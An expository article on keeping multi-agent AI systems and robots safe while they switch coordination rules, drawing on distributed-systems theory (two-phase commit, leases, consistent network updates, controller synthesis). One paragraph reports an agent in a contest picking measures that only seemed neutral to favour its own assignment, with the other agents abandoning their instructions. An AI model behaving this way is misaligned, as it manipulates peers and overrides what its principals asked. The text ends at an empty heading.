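# Keeping AI agents safe while they change their coordination agreements

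## What happens when agents change an agreement

A coordination agreement is the set of rules, roles and promises that several agents rely on when they act together. An agent here is anything that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, such as a program built around a large language model, a warehouse robot or a driverless car. Agents, like people, need agreements because each one usually has to act before it can see what the others are doing. A shared rule gives it a reasonable basis for predicting what they will do.

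Agreements go out of date, for example when someone finds a better way to divide the work, a supplier drops out, or a newer model replaces an older one. The agents then have to switch to a new agreement, usually while they keep working. Even if both agreements are good, the switch can be dangerous because some agents may adopt the new agreement before others do, and work begun under the old rules may still be unfinished.

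### Agreements between AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which several agents operate and can affect what each other does or knows. Agents may do this through messages, or through a file or calendar that two of them edit. The report cautions that words like "negotiating" and "colluding" describe a pattern of behaviour and imply nothing about understanding or intent. The same caution applies to "agreeing" and "promising".

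The simplest agreements divide up a task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that the AI company Anthropic set to work on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead was responsible for splitting up the problem and assigning the parts to 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They took 28.7 hours. In an earlier project with the same goal, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. Suppose the lead had changed the claiming rule halfway through so that claims expired after an hour. A helper that missed the notice would keep working on its lemma after its claim expired, while a second helper, following the new rule, started on the same lemma.

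All those agents worked for one owner. Agents with different owners need more explicit arrangements. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes some for two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files. Before it touches anything, each agent announces an intent, which includes its goal, the files it will change, and how long the announcement stands. A coordinator program compares the intents and reports overlaps. An agent can later withdraw or replace its intent, and another agent can take it over if the first becomes unavailable.

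Agents that buy and sell need agreements about money and permission. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies using Amazon's AWS Marketplace can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases need a person's approval. Other agreements are made only in conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees haggled in ordinary language, with no preset protocol, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The deals were promises until the employees exchanged the goods in person.

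Vehicles sharing a road need the barest agreement of all, which is to keep to one side.

A protocol is the part of an agreement that sets which messages or actions the agents may use, in what order, and what they mean. The rest of the agreement covers matters like those that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups under topology, authority, synchronization and aggregation, which are roughly who talks to whom, who decides, who waits for whom, and how separate answers are combined. The same paper points to a complication specific to language models, in which the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds with no obvious error at any step. Two agents may therefore end up following different agreements even though no one decided to change anything.

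### Two robots in a corridor

A corridor runs north to south and is just wide enough for two robots side by side. One robot drives north and the other drives south. Under the old agreement each robot keeps to its left, and under the new one to its right. The northbound robot's left is the west side and the southbound robot's left is the east side, so two robots that both keep left use opposite sides. Each robot may be following either agreement, so there are four combinations.

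| Northbound robot | Southbound robot | Sides they take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| old rule (left) | old rule (left) | west and east | they pass |
| new rule (right) | new rule (right) | east and west | they pass |
| new rule (right) | old rule (left) | east and east | they collide |
| old rule (left) | new rule (right) | west and west | they collide |

In the two bad rows, neither robot has malfunctioned. Each correctly follows a rule that is safe when everyone follows it. Reid and colleagues make the general point that failures of this kind cannot be broken down into separate failures by individual agents, so governance should address the whole system.

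The lesson has a short formal statement. Let each of $n$ agents follow either the old rule $O$ or the new rule $N$, and write the state of the group as a list $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Then

$$\text{Safe}(O,\dots,O)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Safe}(N,\dots,N)\ \not\Rightarrow\ \text{Safe}(r)\ \text{ for a mixed } r.$$

Some mixtures of old and new rules are safe. If the old rule were "slow to walking pace" and the new one "slow to half of walking pace", any mixture would do. But we can't infer whether a mixture is safe from the fact that the robots are safe when they all follow the same version. If ten robots can each follow either version, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, of which 1,022 are mixed. A team that thoroughly tests the old version and then the new one has tested only two of these combinations.

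Changing over gradually does not help by itself either. When $k$ of the $n$ robots have switched, $k(n-k)$ pairs follow different rules, and any of those pairs will collide if it meets head-on in the corridor. With ten robots, 9 of the 45 pairs follow different rules after the first switch, and 25 do after the fifth. Switching one robot a day would keep the corridor dangerous for more than a week, with the greatest danger halfway through.

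Teams of language models can also run into trouble when they mix old and new agreements. *TeamTR* (2026) reports on replacing one member of a team of Qwen2.5 models with a model from the next generation, Qwen3. The agents share one running text, so every agent reads details such as the standing instructions and the format for calling a tool. Mismatches in these details can lead the whole team into situations it did not meet before. *TeamTR* addressed this by imposing one protocol on all the agents before and after the swap, which meant turning off Qwen3's mode for writing out tagged reasoning. It also trained the new agent on its predecessor's outputs until the two behaved alike on 500 sampled contexts. The new agent therefore joined under the old agreement, which avoided the mixture but gave up some of what was new in Qwen3.

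Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding a session to mix two models of coordination. In the first, an agent changes the shared files and then reports the change; in the second, it proposes a change and waits for authorization. Each session's model is declared at the start. If a session mixed the two, a teammate who received a report of a finished change could not tell whether anyone had reviewed it. But a team that wants to move from the first model to the second has to end the session and open another, and the rule doesn't cover what happens to half-finished work.

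Formal proofs can also stop applying when agents change their agreement. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for specifying who sends what to whom, separately from the models' unpredictable outputs. Its method generates a program for each agent from one overall specification and guarantees that these programs cannot deadlock, meaning they cannot all end up waiting for one another. The proof covers programs generated from the same specification, so it no longer applies if one agent runs its program from version 1 while another runs its program from version 2.

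### Words for the time in between

A transition begins when the first agent leaves the old agreement and ends when the last agent adopts the new one. A mixed state is a moment in a transition when some agents follow the old agreement and others follow the new one. A transition can happen without any mixed states. For example, if two robots both park before either learns the new rule, they follow neither agreement for a while and don't collide.

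An invariant is a condition that must always be true, including during the transition. In the corridor, the invariant is that no two robots occupy the same spot. Choosing an invariant takes some judgement, because a condition that is too strict, such as "each robot always knows the other's rule", makes every change impossible, and one that is too loose allows the crash.

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something wanted eventually happens. Robots that park and never move again satisfy safety but not liveness, because they never do their work. An observer can point to the moment when safety is violated, but can't identify a liveness violation as clearly, since a robot that has waited an hour might still move in the next minute. Designers tend to keep agents safe during a changeover by making them wait, so liveness is usually the property that suffers.

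A commitment is a promise by one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to bring something about, possibly on a condition. An outstanding obligation is a commitment made under the old agreement that the debtor has not fulfilled, the creditor has not released, and the parties have not replaced, even if its condition has not yet been met. If the organisers of a marketplace like Anthropic's decide on Wednesday that all prices include delivery, an agent that sold a bicycle on Tuesday still owes the bicycle. Whether it also owes delivery depends on whether the new rule applies to earlier sales. An agent that promised on Tuesday "it is yours if nobody offers more by Friday" also has an outstanding obligation. Conditional promises like this are the easiest to lose because they would not appear on a list of unfinished jobs.

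One proposal is to keep agreements so short-lived that they never need changing. *Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) describes a logistics agent whose port has closed in a storm. The agent states its aim, to land a container within 200 kilometres at a sensible cost, and negotiates terms with whichever warehouses and carriers can help. The agreement lasts from the start of the interaction until the parties acknowledge completion. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The approach also works only for tasks that end before circumstances change. Moving a container takes days, and if a second storm came on the third day, the agreement would still be in force and only half carried out.

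### Three ways to make the change

If both robots switched at the same instant, they would avoid a mixed state, but they cannot guarantee simultaneous switching over a link that can lose or delay messages, as the next section explains. That leaves three basic methods.

The oldest method is to stop everyone during the change. Sweden moved its road traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. Popular Science reports that drivers stopped at 4:50 in the morning, crossed to the other side, stopped again and waited ten minutes before driving on. The pause mattered because anyone who set off early on the right would have met stopped cars that had not yet moved over. Much of the work came beforehand, such as painting new road lines and hiding them under black tape. Trains and the Stockholm metro safely stayed on the left, since mixed rules are dangerous only among agents that meet. Stopping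 is simple to reason about, but every agent loses working time, and someone must be able to give an order that reaches them all.

Some evidence suggests that making agents wait helps even when no rule is changing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each had their own agent working on a shared budget, codebase or food order. Group results were worse in all four environments than when one agent served everybody. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failures than rerunning the task.

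The alternative to stopping is to run both agreements for a while. Every robot learns the new rule while keeping the old one. When two robots approach each other, they first exchange a signal, then keep right if both have learned to and left otherwise. Once every robot has learned to keep right, the owners can retire the old rule. The drawback is that each robot must carry two sets of rules and have a reliable way to tell which one applies in each encounter.

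Agents can also let business begun under the old agreement finish under its rules. Robots already in the corridor keep left until they are through. Robots that arrive later keep right, but they wait outside until all the earlier ones have left, because the two groups must not meet. People often do this with contracts. For example, leases signed before a certain date may continue under their old terms. The old agreement then stays in force until the last business begun under it is finished, which might take seconds for a corridor and years for a lease.

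The options for handling a change depend partly on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner can order all the agents to halt, but nobody can do this in an open environment, where some agents may also never receive notice that a rule has changed.

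### Where the knowledge comes from, and what can go wrong

People have only recently begun to connect AI agents deliberately. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations seldom built such systems. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to several worker agents at once. Most knowledge about changing an agreement safely therefore comes from older research. Control engineers study when it is safe for a machine to switch between modes, each with its own control law and behaviour. Distributed systems researchers study how to upgrade a service that runs on many computers without shutting it down, which requires old and new versions to work together for a time. A third group studies commitments among agents, including who may cancel, alter or hand over a promise, and what they owe when they do.

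These fields concentrate on different failures. Actions are incompatible when each is correct on its own but they cannot both happen, as in the corridor example. Authority is split when two agents, or two halves of a group, each act as the one entitled to decide. Obligations get lost when, for example, a buyer, a supplier and a carrier rearrange a delivery and leave nobody responsible for the last leg. Physical instability affects machines such as aircraft and robot arms, which can be steady under either of two control laws but begin to swing when they alternate between them.

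A party may also act opportunistically, using the change for its own gain. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a small example in which three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, they settled the conflict by agreeing to a performance contest. In one of these, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losers gave up their own instructions and accepted the result.

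## Why agents cannot all switch at the same instant

Before the robots in the corridor can switch at the same moment, they have to agree on that moment by sending messages over an unreliable radio link.

### The coordinated attack

Jim Gray posed this problem in 1978 as a story about two generals. In the version Halpern and Moses (1990) give in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, two divisions of an army camp on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and might get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

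General A sends "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that B would stay put without it, so A won't attack until B confirms. B's confirmation arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. B knows that A was waiting for it, so B won't attack until A confirms the confirmation. A sends that and then has to wait for B again. However many messages get through, the general who sent the latest one doesn't know whether it arrived.

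A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that it sometimes leads to an attack. Of all the nights that could end in an attack, pick one with the fewest delivered messages. The number isn't zero, because generals with no plan who hear nothing stay where they are. So there is a last message to arrive, and its sender attacks without learning whether it did. Now suppose the enemy captures the messenger on that last trip and on every later one. The sender has seen the same things and still attacks, so the other general must attack too. This night also ends in an attack but has one fewer delivered message. That contradicts our choice of a night with the fewest, so no such procedure exists.

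The same argument applies to the two robots, with "keep right" in place of "attack". It holds even if every message gets through, as long as the link could have lost one.

Halpern and Moses prove that even with looser timing, no procedure can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. A high probability is achievable, though. If each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, a robot could send six copies of "switch at noon" and switch at noon whether or not they arrive. If the losses are independent, the other robot would miss all six about once in a million attempts. The risk is higher if one fault, such as a dead radio, can lose all six copies together.

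### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' trouble in terms of what each of them knows. In their model, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$", $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$", and so on. A fact is common knowledge when every one of these levels holds:

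$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Whenever two generals following a correct procedure attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A correct procedure never lets one general attack alone, so a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. Therefore, whenever both attack, both know it. It follows that both also know that both know it, and the same step can be repeated without end.

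Agents can't reach all those levels of knowledge by exchanging messages, because each delivered message adds at most one level. If a link may lose messages, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

Processors can fail to gain common knowledge even over a link that never loses a message. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds. After R2 sends a message, each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds. If $\varepsilon$ is one millisecond, they reach a thousand levels in a second, but common knowledge requires infinitely many. Uncertainty about the delay causes the problem. If every message took exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds, the sending would become common knowledge after $\varepsilon$ seconds. Real systems always have some uncertainty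 of this kind, so strictly speaking their processors can never gain common knowledge of anything new.

Computers coordinate routinely even though they cannot all act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses argue that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which few tasks need. Agents can often manage by reaching the same decision at different times, or by acting within a known interval of one another.

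### Two-phase commit

Databases use a procedure called two-phase commit to reach the same decision at different times. When one transaction changes records on several computers, either all of them must keep the change or all must discard it. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the messages. For ten robots and a coordinator program, they would run like this:

1. One robot gets ready to switch and sends "prepared" to the coordinator.
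2. The coordinator sends "prepare" to the other nine.
3. Each of the nine that is willing gets ready and replies "prepared", which is a yes vote. An unwilling robot aborts.
4. When the coordinator has ten yes votes, it records the decision and sends "commit" to all ten. If a vote doesn't come in time, it sends "abort".

A successful change takes 29 messages and four message delays.

The "commit" messages arrive at different times, so some robots start the new rule before others. A robot that kept driving on the left after voting yes could meet one already driving on the right. To prevent this, each robot can park when it votes yes. The coordinator sends "commit" only after all ten have voted yes, so no robot is still driving on the left when the first one starts driving on the right. If the coordinator aborts instead, the parked robots resume driving on the left, and none can have started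 on the right.

But a parked robot may have to stay parked for a long time. A robot can refuse the change on its own until it votes yes. After that, it must learn the result before it can back out or go ahead. *Distributed Recovery*, a textbook chapter by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, calls this interval the uncertainty period. If the coordinator fails after all the votes are in but before any robot hears the result, every robot has to keep waiting.

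A participant can't always learn the outcome by asking the others. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes three sites, including a coordinator. The third site votes yes, and then the coordinator and the second site crash. The second site may have received "commit" and acted on it, or one of the crashed sites may have aborted. The third site has seen the same messages either way, so it has to wait for one of the crashed sites to recover. The problem is worse for robots, because a robot that seems to have crashed may only have lost its radio link and may still be driving.

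No commit procedure can remove the uncertainty period altogether, because each agent would have to cast its vote and learn everyone else's at the same instant. Skeen adds an intermediate state between voting and committing, so that each agent first learns that everyone has voted yes and commits only in a later step. The surviving agents can then work out a safe decision from their own states. His proof assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which sites have crashed, conditions that are hard to meet for robots communicating by radio. Other designs appoint a new coordinator when the old one stops responding, but Gray and Lamport point out that two processes may then both act as coordinator. Their own version has several coordinators and makes progress while a majority of them work. The section on changing who has the authority to decide discusses this approach.

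### One crash is enough

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that neither two-phase commit nor any other deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision in a fully asynchronous system if even one process may stop without warning.

Some assumptions in "Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" make agreement easier than it is in practice. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and no process sends false messages. The processes don't have to act simultaneously, and only one of them has to decide eventually, provided that no two decide differently and that both "yes" and "no" are possible outcomes. The assumptions about time make agreement difficult. Messages can take arbitrarily long, and processes can run at any speed. There are no synchronized clocks, so processes can't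 use time-outs, and no process can tell whether another has died or is merely slow.

Fischer and colleagues first show that either outcome is still possible from some initial state. Suppose instead that the starting votes always settled the result. If the votes were changed one process at a time, from a set that leads to "no" to a set that leads to "yes", the result would flip at some point when a single process, $p$, changed its vote. But $p$ might stop before sending anything. The others would then see the same thing in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, some order of events delivers the oldest waiting message and leaves the result undecided. Repeating this gives a run in which every message arrives and no process ever decides.

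A run in which the agents never decide requires persistently unlucky timing. The theorem doesn't imply that such a run is likely, or that agents will make conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways around the result, which are to assume more about timing or to accept a weaker guarantee, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Gray and Lamport's protocol relies on timing to make progress, but not to keep decisions consistent. A changeover built this way may stall if messages are slow, but slow messages can't make one robot commit while another aborts.

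### What clocks buy

Suppose each agent has a clock, and any two clocks differ by at most $e$ at any moment. The agents agree on a time $T$. Each agent stops following the old rule when its own clock reads $T$ and starts following the new rule when that clock reads $T+e$.

The two rules can then never overlap. If some agent has started the new rule, its clock reads at least $T+e$. Every other clock is at most $e$ behind, so it reads at least $T$, and its owner has stopped following the old rule. Each agent must therefore pause for $e$ between the two rules. Up to $2e$ can pass between when the first agent stops following the old rule and when the last agent starts the new one.

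With $e = 50$ milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres while following neither rule. It can't stop in that distance, and the cars around it may be following either the old rule or the new one, so its behaviour during the gap has to be safe under both. A rule about who goes first when lanes merge is easy to change this way, because a car can avoid starting a merge for 50 milliseconds. A rule about which side of the road to use is much harder to change, because a moving car is always on one side or the other. The cars would have to stop first, as Swedish drivers did.

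Clocks don't remove the generals' problem, because the agents still have to agree on $T$. If the announcement can get lost, an agent may miss it and keep using the old rule after $T$. Switching at $T$ works if the agents have $T$ from the start, for example in the software they ship with, or if the network guarantees delivery within a known time. Halpern and Moses give an example in which a message takes at most $\varepsilon$ to arrive and the two clocks differ by at most $\delta$. The sender, R2, writes the sending time $t_S$ on the message, and each side can be sure it has arrived once its own clock reads $t_S + \varepsilon + \delta$.

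### Permission that expires

An agent that misses an announcement can still stop in time if its permission to follow the old rule expires on its own. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced this idea in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited period. In their example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease and can reuse its copy for that long without asking the server. Anyone who wants to install a new version has to wait until each leaseholder has approved the change or its lease has expired.

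A fleet could treat the old traffic rule in the same way. The coordinator gives each robot a ten-second lease that permits it to keep left, and renews the lease while the rule stands. To change the rule, the coordinator stops renewing and asks the robots to give up their leases. The robots it can reach park at once, and any it can't reach park when their leases run out. After that, the coordinator can safely tell the parked robots to keep right, even if it hasn't heard from a missing one. The transition is unfinished because the missing robot hasn't learned the new rule, but that robot is no longer following the old one.

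The holder's lease has to end before the coordinator considers it over. Gray and Cheriton therefore subtract the time $d$ that the lease takes to arrive and an allowance $e$ for clock differences. If the coordinator counts a term of $t_s$, the holder can use

$$t_c = \max(0,\ t_s - d - e).$$

A ten-second lease that takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, with clocks up to 50 milliseconds apart, is good for 9.93 seconds.

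Clock errors are dangerous in one direction only. If the coordinator's clock runs fast or the robot's runs slow, the coordinator may bring in the new rule while the robot is still following the old one. The opposite errors make the robot stop early, which requires extra renewals. Leases need at least a known limit on how fast the clocks drift apart. The coordinator can then express the lease as a duration, so the clocks don't have to show the same time. A clock that loses one second in every 10,000 falls a millisecond behind during a ten-second lease.

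Leases reduce availability. One unreachable robot can keep the others waiting for up to ten seconds. A robot that loses contact has to stop when its lease expires, even if no agreement is being changed. It needs somewhere safe to stop or, if it is moving fast, a fallback controller like those in the section on switching control modes. A coordinator that restarts after a crash must honour the leases it granted earlier, most simply by waiting for the longest one to expire before changing anything.

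Shorter leases reduce these delays but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of file use, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping unshared files consistent to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases saved little more. Robots may need a different lease length, since an outdated traffic rule can do damage much faster than an outdated file. The Andrew file system in effect gave its clients leases that never expired. If the server lost contact with a client, it let other users change the file anyway, and the client could keep using the old copy until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

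## Finding and proving a safe moment to switch

A fleet can use leases or clocks to ensure that every robot stops following the old rule before any robot starts following the new one. But a robot may still be partway through a job that doesn't fit the new rule when it switches, so designers also have to find a moment when the change won't break work in progress.

### Idle components that others still need

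Replacing a program while it is idle can still cause failures, as Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues (2017) show in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. Their example is a web service with four components, which are separate programs that send one another requests. A portal gets a token from a login component and passes it to a processing component. The processing component asks the login component to verify the token, and then queries a database. The login component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it. If an engineer installs a version with different encryption during that gap, the new version can't verify the old token. The user's request then fails even though neither version is faulty, as in the corridor example.

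*The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) defines a component as quiescent when it is not taking part in any exchange and will not start one, and no other component has started or will start an exchange that needs it. An engineer can then replace the component without understanding its job, because no unfinished exchange depends on it.

To make a component quiescent, a manager program stops every component that might call it, directly or through others, from starting new work. Those components finish the work they have begun and keep answering requests so that others can finish too. The engineer then replaces the component and lets the others resume. The drawback is that many components have to stop. To replace the login component, the manager must pause both the portal and the processing component, which make up most of the service, because they could call the login component,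 even if their current work never will.

Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, called tranquillity, in 2007. It lets an engineer replace a component without waiting for exchanges that have finished with it or haven't reached it yet. This causes much less disruption, but it allows an unsafe replacement in the login example. The portal has finished with the login component and the processing component hasn't called it yet, so the login component counts as tranquil during the gap in which replacing it breaks the token. Tranquillity relies on the assumption that the processing component's exchanges with other components are independent of the portal's. When Baresi and colleagues tried it on a travel-booking application, the chance of an inconsistent result was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the workload.

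Their own condition, version consistency, treats a user's request and everything done on its behalf as one unit. No unit may use both the old and the new version of a component. Let $\mathrm{ext}(T)$ be the set containing a request $T$ and all the requests that follow from it, and let $h_X$ be the component that handles request $X$. If $c$ is the old version and $c'$ the new one, then $T$ is version consistent when

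$$\neg\exists\, T_1, T_2 \in \mathrm{ext}(T):\quad h_{T_1} = c \ \wedge\ h_{T_2} = c'.$$

An engineer may replace the login component before it issues the token or after it has verified the token, but not in between. To recognise these moments, the components keep two kinds of marks for each user's request. A "future" mark pointing at the login component means that some component may still call it for this request, and a "past" mark means that one already has. The engineer has to wait while the login component is busy, or while any single request has both kinds of mark pointing at that component.

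Such a moment may never come by itself on a busy service. Baresi and colleagues tested this on the travel application, which had 14 components and normally took about three seconds to answer. With a new request arriving every 150 milliseconds on average, they tried to replace a component that each booking used several times. When they only waited for a safe moment, they still hadn't been able to replace it after 30 seconds. Holding back requests that hadn't yet used the component made the replacement possible, but delayed answers by up to two seconds. Keeping both versions running, and sending each request to the version it had started with, cut the delay to under half a second. Quiescence delayed answers by up to three seconds.

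The marks also add overhead. Quiescence needed 12 management messages for this replacement, while running both versions needed about 750 at the highest request rate. For another component under heavy load, holding back requests caused 20 to 30 percent more disruption on average than quiescence did.

All these conditions forbid some moments that would have been safe. Baresi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide whether every update is safe, even if the new version works when installed from the start and the component is idle. Suppose component A computes $g(g(2))$ by calling component B twice, and the answer should be 0. B's old function $g$ always returns 0. Its new function $g'$ returns 1 for input 2 and 0 for input 1, and for any other input it runs some program $h$ and then returns 0. After a clean restart, A still gets 0, since $g'(g'(2)) = g'(1) = 0$. But if an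 engineer replaces B between the two calls, A computes $g'(g(2)) = g'(0)$, which runs $h$, so A gets its answer only if $h$ eventually stops. An algorithm that could judge every such update could also tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

### Stamping each message with a version

The same problem arises in computer networks, where the units of work are much smaller. A network switch uses a table of rules to forward packets, the small pieces that computers divide messages into. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues point out in *Abstractions for Network Update* (2012) that a network often behaves incorrectly during an update, even when the configurations before and after it are both correct.

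Take an office network with an entry switch and two filters. The entry switch sends guests' packets through filter F1, which blocks access to the payroll server, and staff packets through filter F2, which allows it. The company wants to swap the filters' jobs, so that guests go through F2, which will block access, and staff go through F1, which will allow it. If an operator changes one device at a time, the network passes through some of these states:

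| Devices already changed | Can guests reach payroll? | Can staff reach payroll? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| entry switch | yes | no |
| F1 | yes | yes |
| F2 | no | no |
| entry switch and F1 | yes | yes |
| entry switch and F2 | no | no |
| F1 and F2 | yes | no |
| all three | no | yes |

The only order that keeps the guests out is to change F2, then the entry switch, then F1. This order also locks staff out of payroll from the first change to the last. It can still fail if the operator hurries, because a guest's packet may leave the entry switch under the old rules and reach F1 after F1 has changed.

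Reitblatt and colleagues solve this by stamping each packet with a version number as it enters the network. The operator first gives both filters the new rules, which apply only to packets stamped 2, and leaves the old rules in place for packets stamped 1. The new rules have no effect yet because no packet is stamped 2. The operator then updates the entry switch to stamp packets 2 and route them by the new rules. Every packet is now handled entirely by the old rules or entirely by the new ones, a property called per-packet consistency. Guests never get through and staff never lose access, even though the devices are updated at different times without stopping traffic.

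The filters have to store both sets of rules until the last old packet has left. Sukapuram and Barua (2015) note in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the basic method doesn't specify how to detect that moment or how to recover if the update fails partway.

A conversation between two computers takes many packets, so Reitblatt and colleagues also define per-flow consistency, under which all the packets in one connection follow the same version. *Morpheus* (Saur, Guha and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a load balancer, which assigns each new connection to one of several servers. If an update sends the rest of a connection to a different server, that server may cut it off. Agents that negotiate would need the same protection. If an offer goes out under an agreement where prices exclude delivery, and the reply comes under one where they include it, stamping each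 message separately won't settle who pays for delivery, so one stamp has to cover the whole negotiation.

Stamps don't preserve a component's memory. Saur and colleagues describe a firewall that accepts packets from an outside computer only if someone inside contacted it first. An operator installs a version that also blacklists outside computers after too many uninvited attempts. If the firewall restarts, it loses its records of who was contacted and can blacklist an outside computer in the middle of a legitimate conversation. Morpheus pauses the affected programs and applies a function $\mu$ that turns the old memory $\sigma$ into the new memory $\sigma' = \mu(\sigma)$. For the firewall, $\mu$ only has to copy the records. A programmer has to write $\mu$, and the quality of the update depends on how well it is written.

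### Rules for the time in between

Some systems never reach a safe moment unless something steers them there, and some changes have no moment that satisfies both the old and new rules. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2018) addresses both problems by computing a controller that manages the changeover. A discrete event controller is a program that picks a machine's high-level actions, such as "fly to cell 4", in response to events it can't control, such as arriving there.

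The designer supplies the old specification, the new one, a model of how the environment behaves, and a transition requirement that defines what may happen during the change. The requirement governs three events that the controller triggers. The controller stops guaranteeing the old specification at *stopOld* and begins guaranteeing the new one at *startNew*. The machine's own setup changes at *reconfig*, for example when the machine loads software for a new sensor.

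Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, apply this method to drones. Let $G$ be the condition that the old specification requires at every moment, $\varphi'$ the new specification, and $\Theta$ the transition requirement. In the basic version of the method, the new controller must satisfy four conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad G \ \mathbf{W}\ \text{stopOld}\\
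&(2)\quad \Theta\\
&(3)\quad \Box\,(\text{startNew} \Rightarrow \varphi')\\
&(4)\quad \Box\,(\text{hotSwap} \Rightarrow (\Diamond\,\text{stopOld} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{reconfig} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{startNew}))
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The formula $G\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{stopOld}$ means that $G$ holds until stopOld happens, or forever if it never does. The new controller replaces the running one at the hotSwap event.

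The fourth condition guarantees progress towards the update. Without it, a controller could satisfy the other three by continuing its old job forever. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2016) observe in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* that earlier automatic methods assumed the running system would eventually reach a safe state. The travel application shows that this assumption can fail badly on a busy system. Condition 4 instead requires the controller to steer the system to a safe state.

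By default, the transition requirement is that at least one specification must be in force at every moment:

$$\Theta_\emptyset = \Box\,(\neg \text{OldStopped} \vee \text{NewStarted}).$$

The controller then has to trigger startNew before stopOld, at a point where it can satisfy both specifications at once. The corridor robots can do this by parking, because a parked robot breaks neither "drive on the left" nor "drive on the right".

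### Computing the controller

A program can find a suitable controller by treating the change as a game against the environment. It combines the models into one map of every situation that could arise and removes those that violate a safety condition. It then removes any situation from which the environment could force a violation whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. To guarantee progress, it works backwards from the finished update and keeps only the situations from which the controller can guarantee reaching it. The controller uses the remaining map to choose its next action in each situation.

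The new controller has to work from every state the old one might be in, because the machine keeps moving while the new controller is being computed. Zudaire and colleagues give the example of a drone that carries packages between places A, B and C and must never fly empty. While it is on its way to C with two packages, its operators change the destinations. If the new controller is ready only after the drone has dropped those packages at C and left with another, it switches to the new mission at once. If it is ready before the drone reaches C, it also switches at once, but it keeps both packages on board because the new mission sends them elsewhere, and picks up a third at C. If the new mission also forbids carrying three packages, the controller instead delivers the two packages under the old rules and picks up the third before switching. This delay follows from the conditions, without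 a programmer having to write it into the controller.

Sometimes no controller exists. In another of their examples, a drone patrols a map of six cells arranged in two columns. The old mission bans the right column and the new one bans the left. The drone is always in one column or the other, so it can't satisfy both missions at once, and the default requirement has no solution. Zudaire and colleagues therefore allow a gap between the missions, during which the drone must stay in the two bottom cells, numbered 4 and 5:

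$$\Theta = \Box\,\big(\text{OldStopped} \Rightarrow ((\text{At.4} \vee \text{At.5})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{NewStarted})\big).$$

With this requirement, a controller exists, but people have to decide whether it is acceptable to cross there. The old no-fly zone kept the area clear for people and other vehicles to work in, and someone has to make sure they have left.

By default, the drone version of the method also drops some of the old mission's unfinished tasks. Zudaire and colleagues change condition 1 so that it protects only the old mission's safety rules, because a strict duty to finish every delivery could rule out changes that need to abandon one. A duty to eventually deliver a package therefore lapses at the changeover unless the designer preserves it in the transition requirement, which the designer may forget to do.

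### What happened in the case studies

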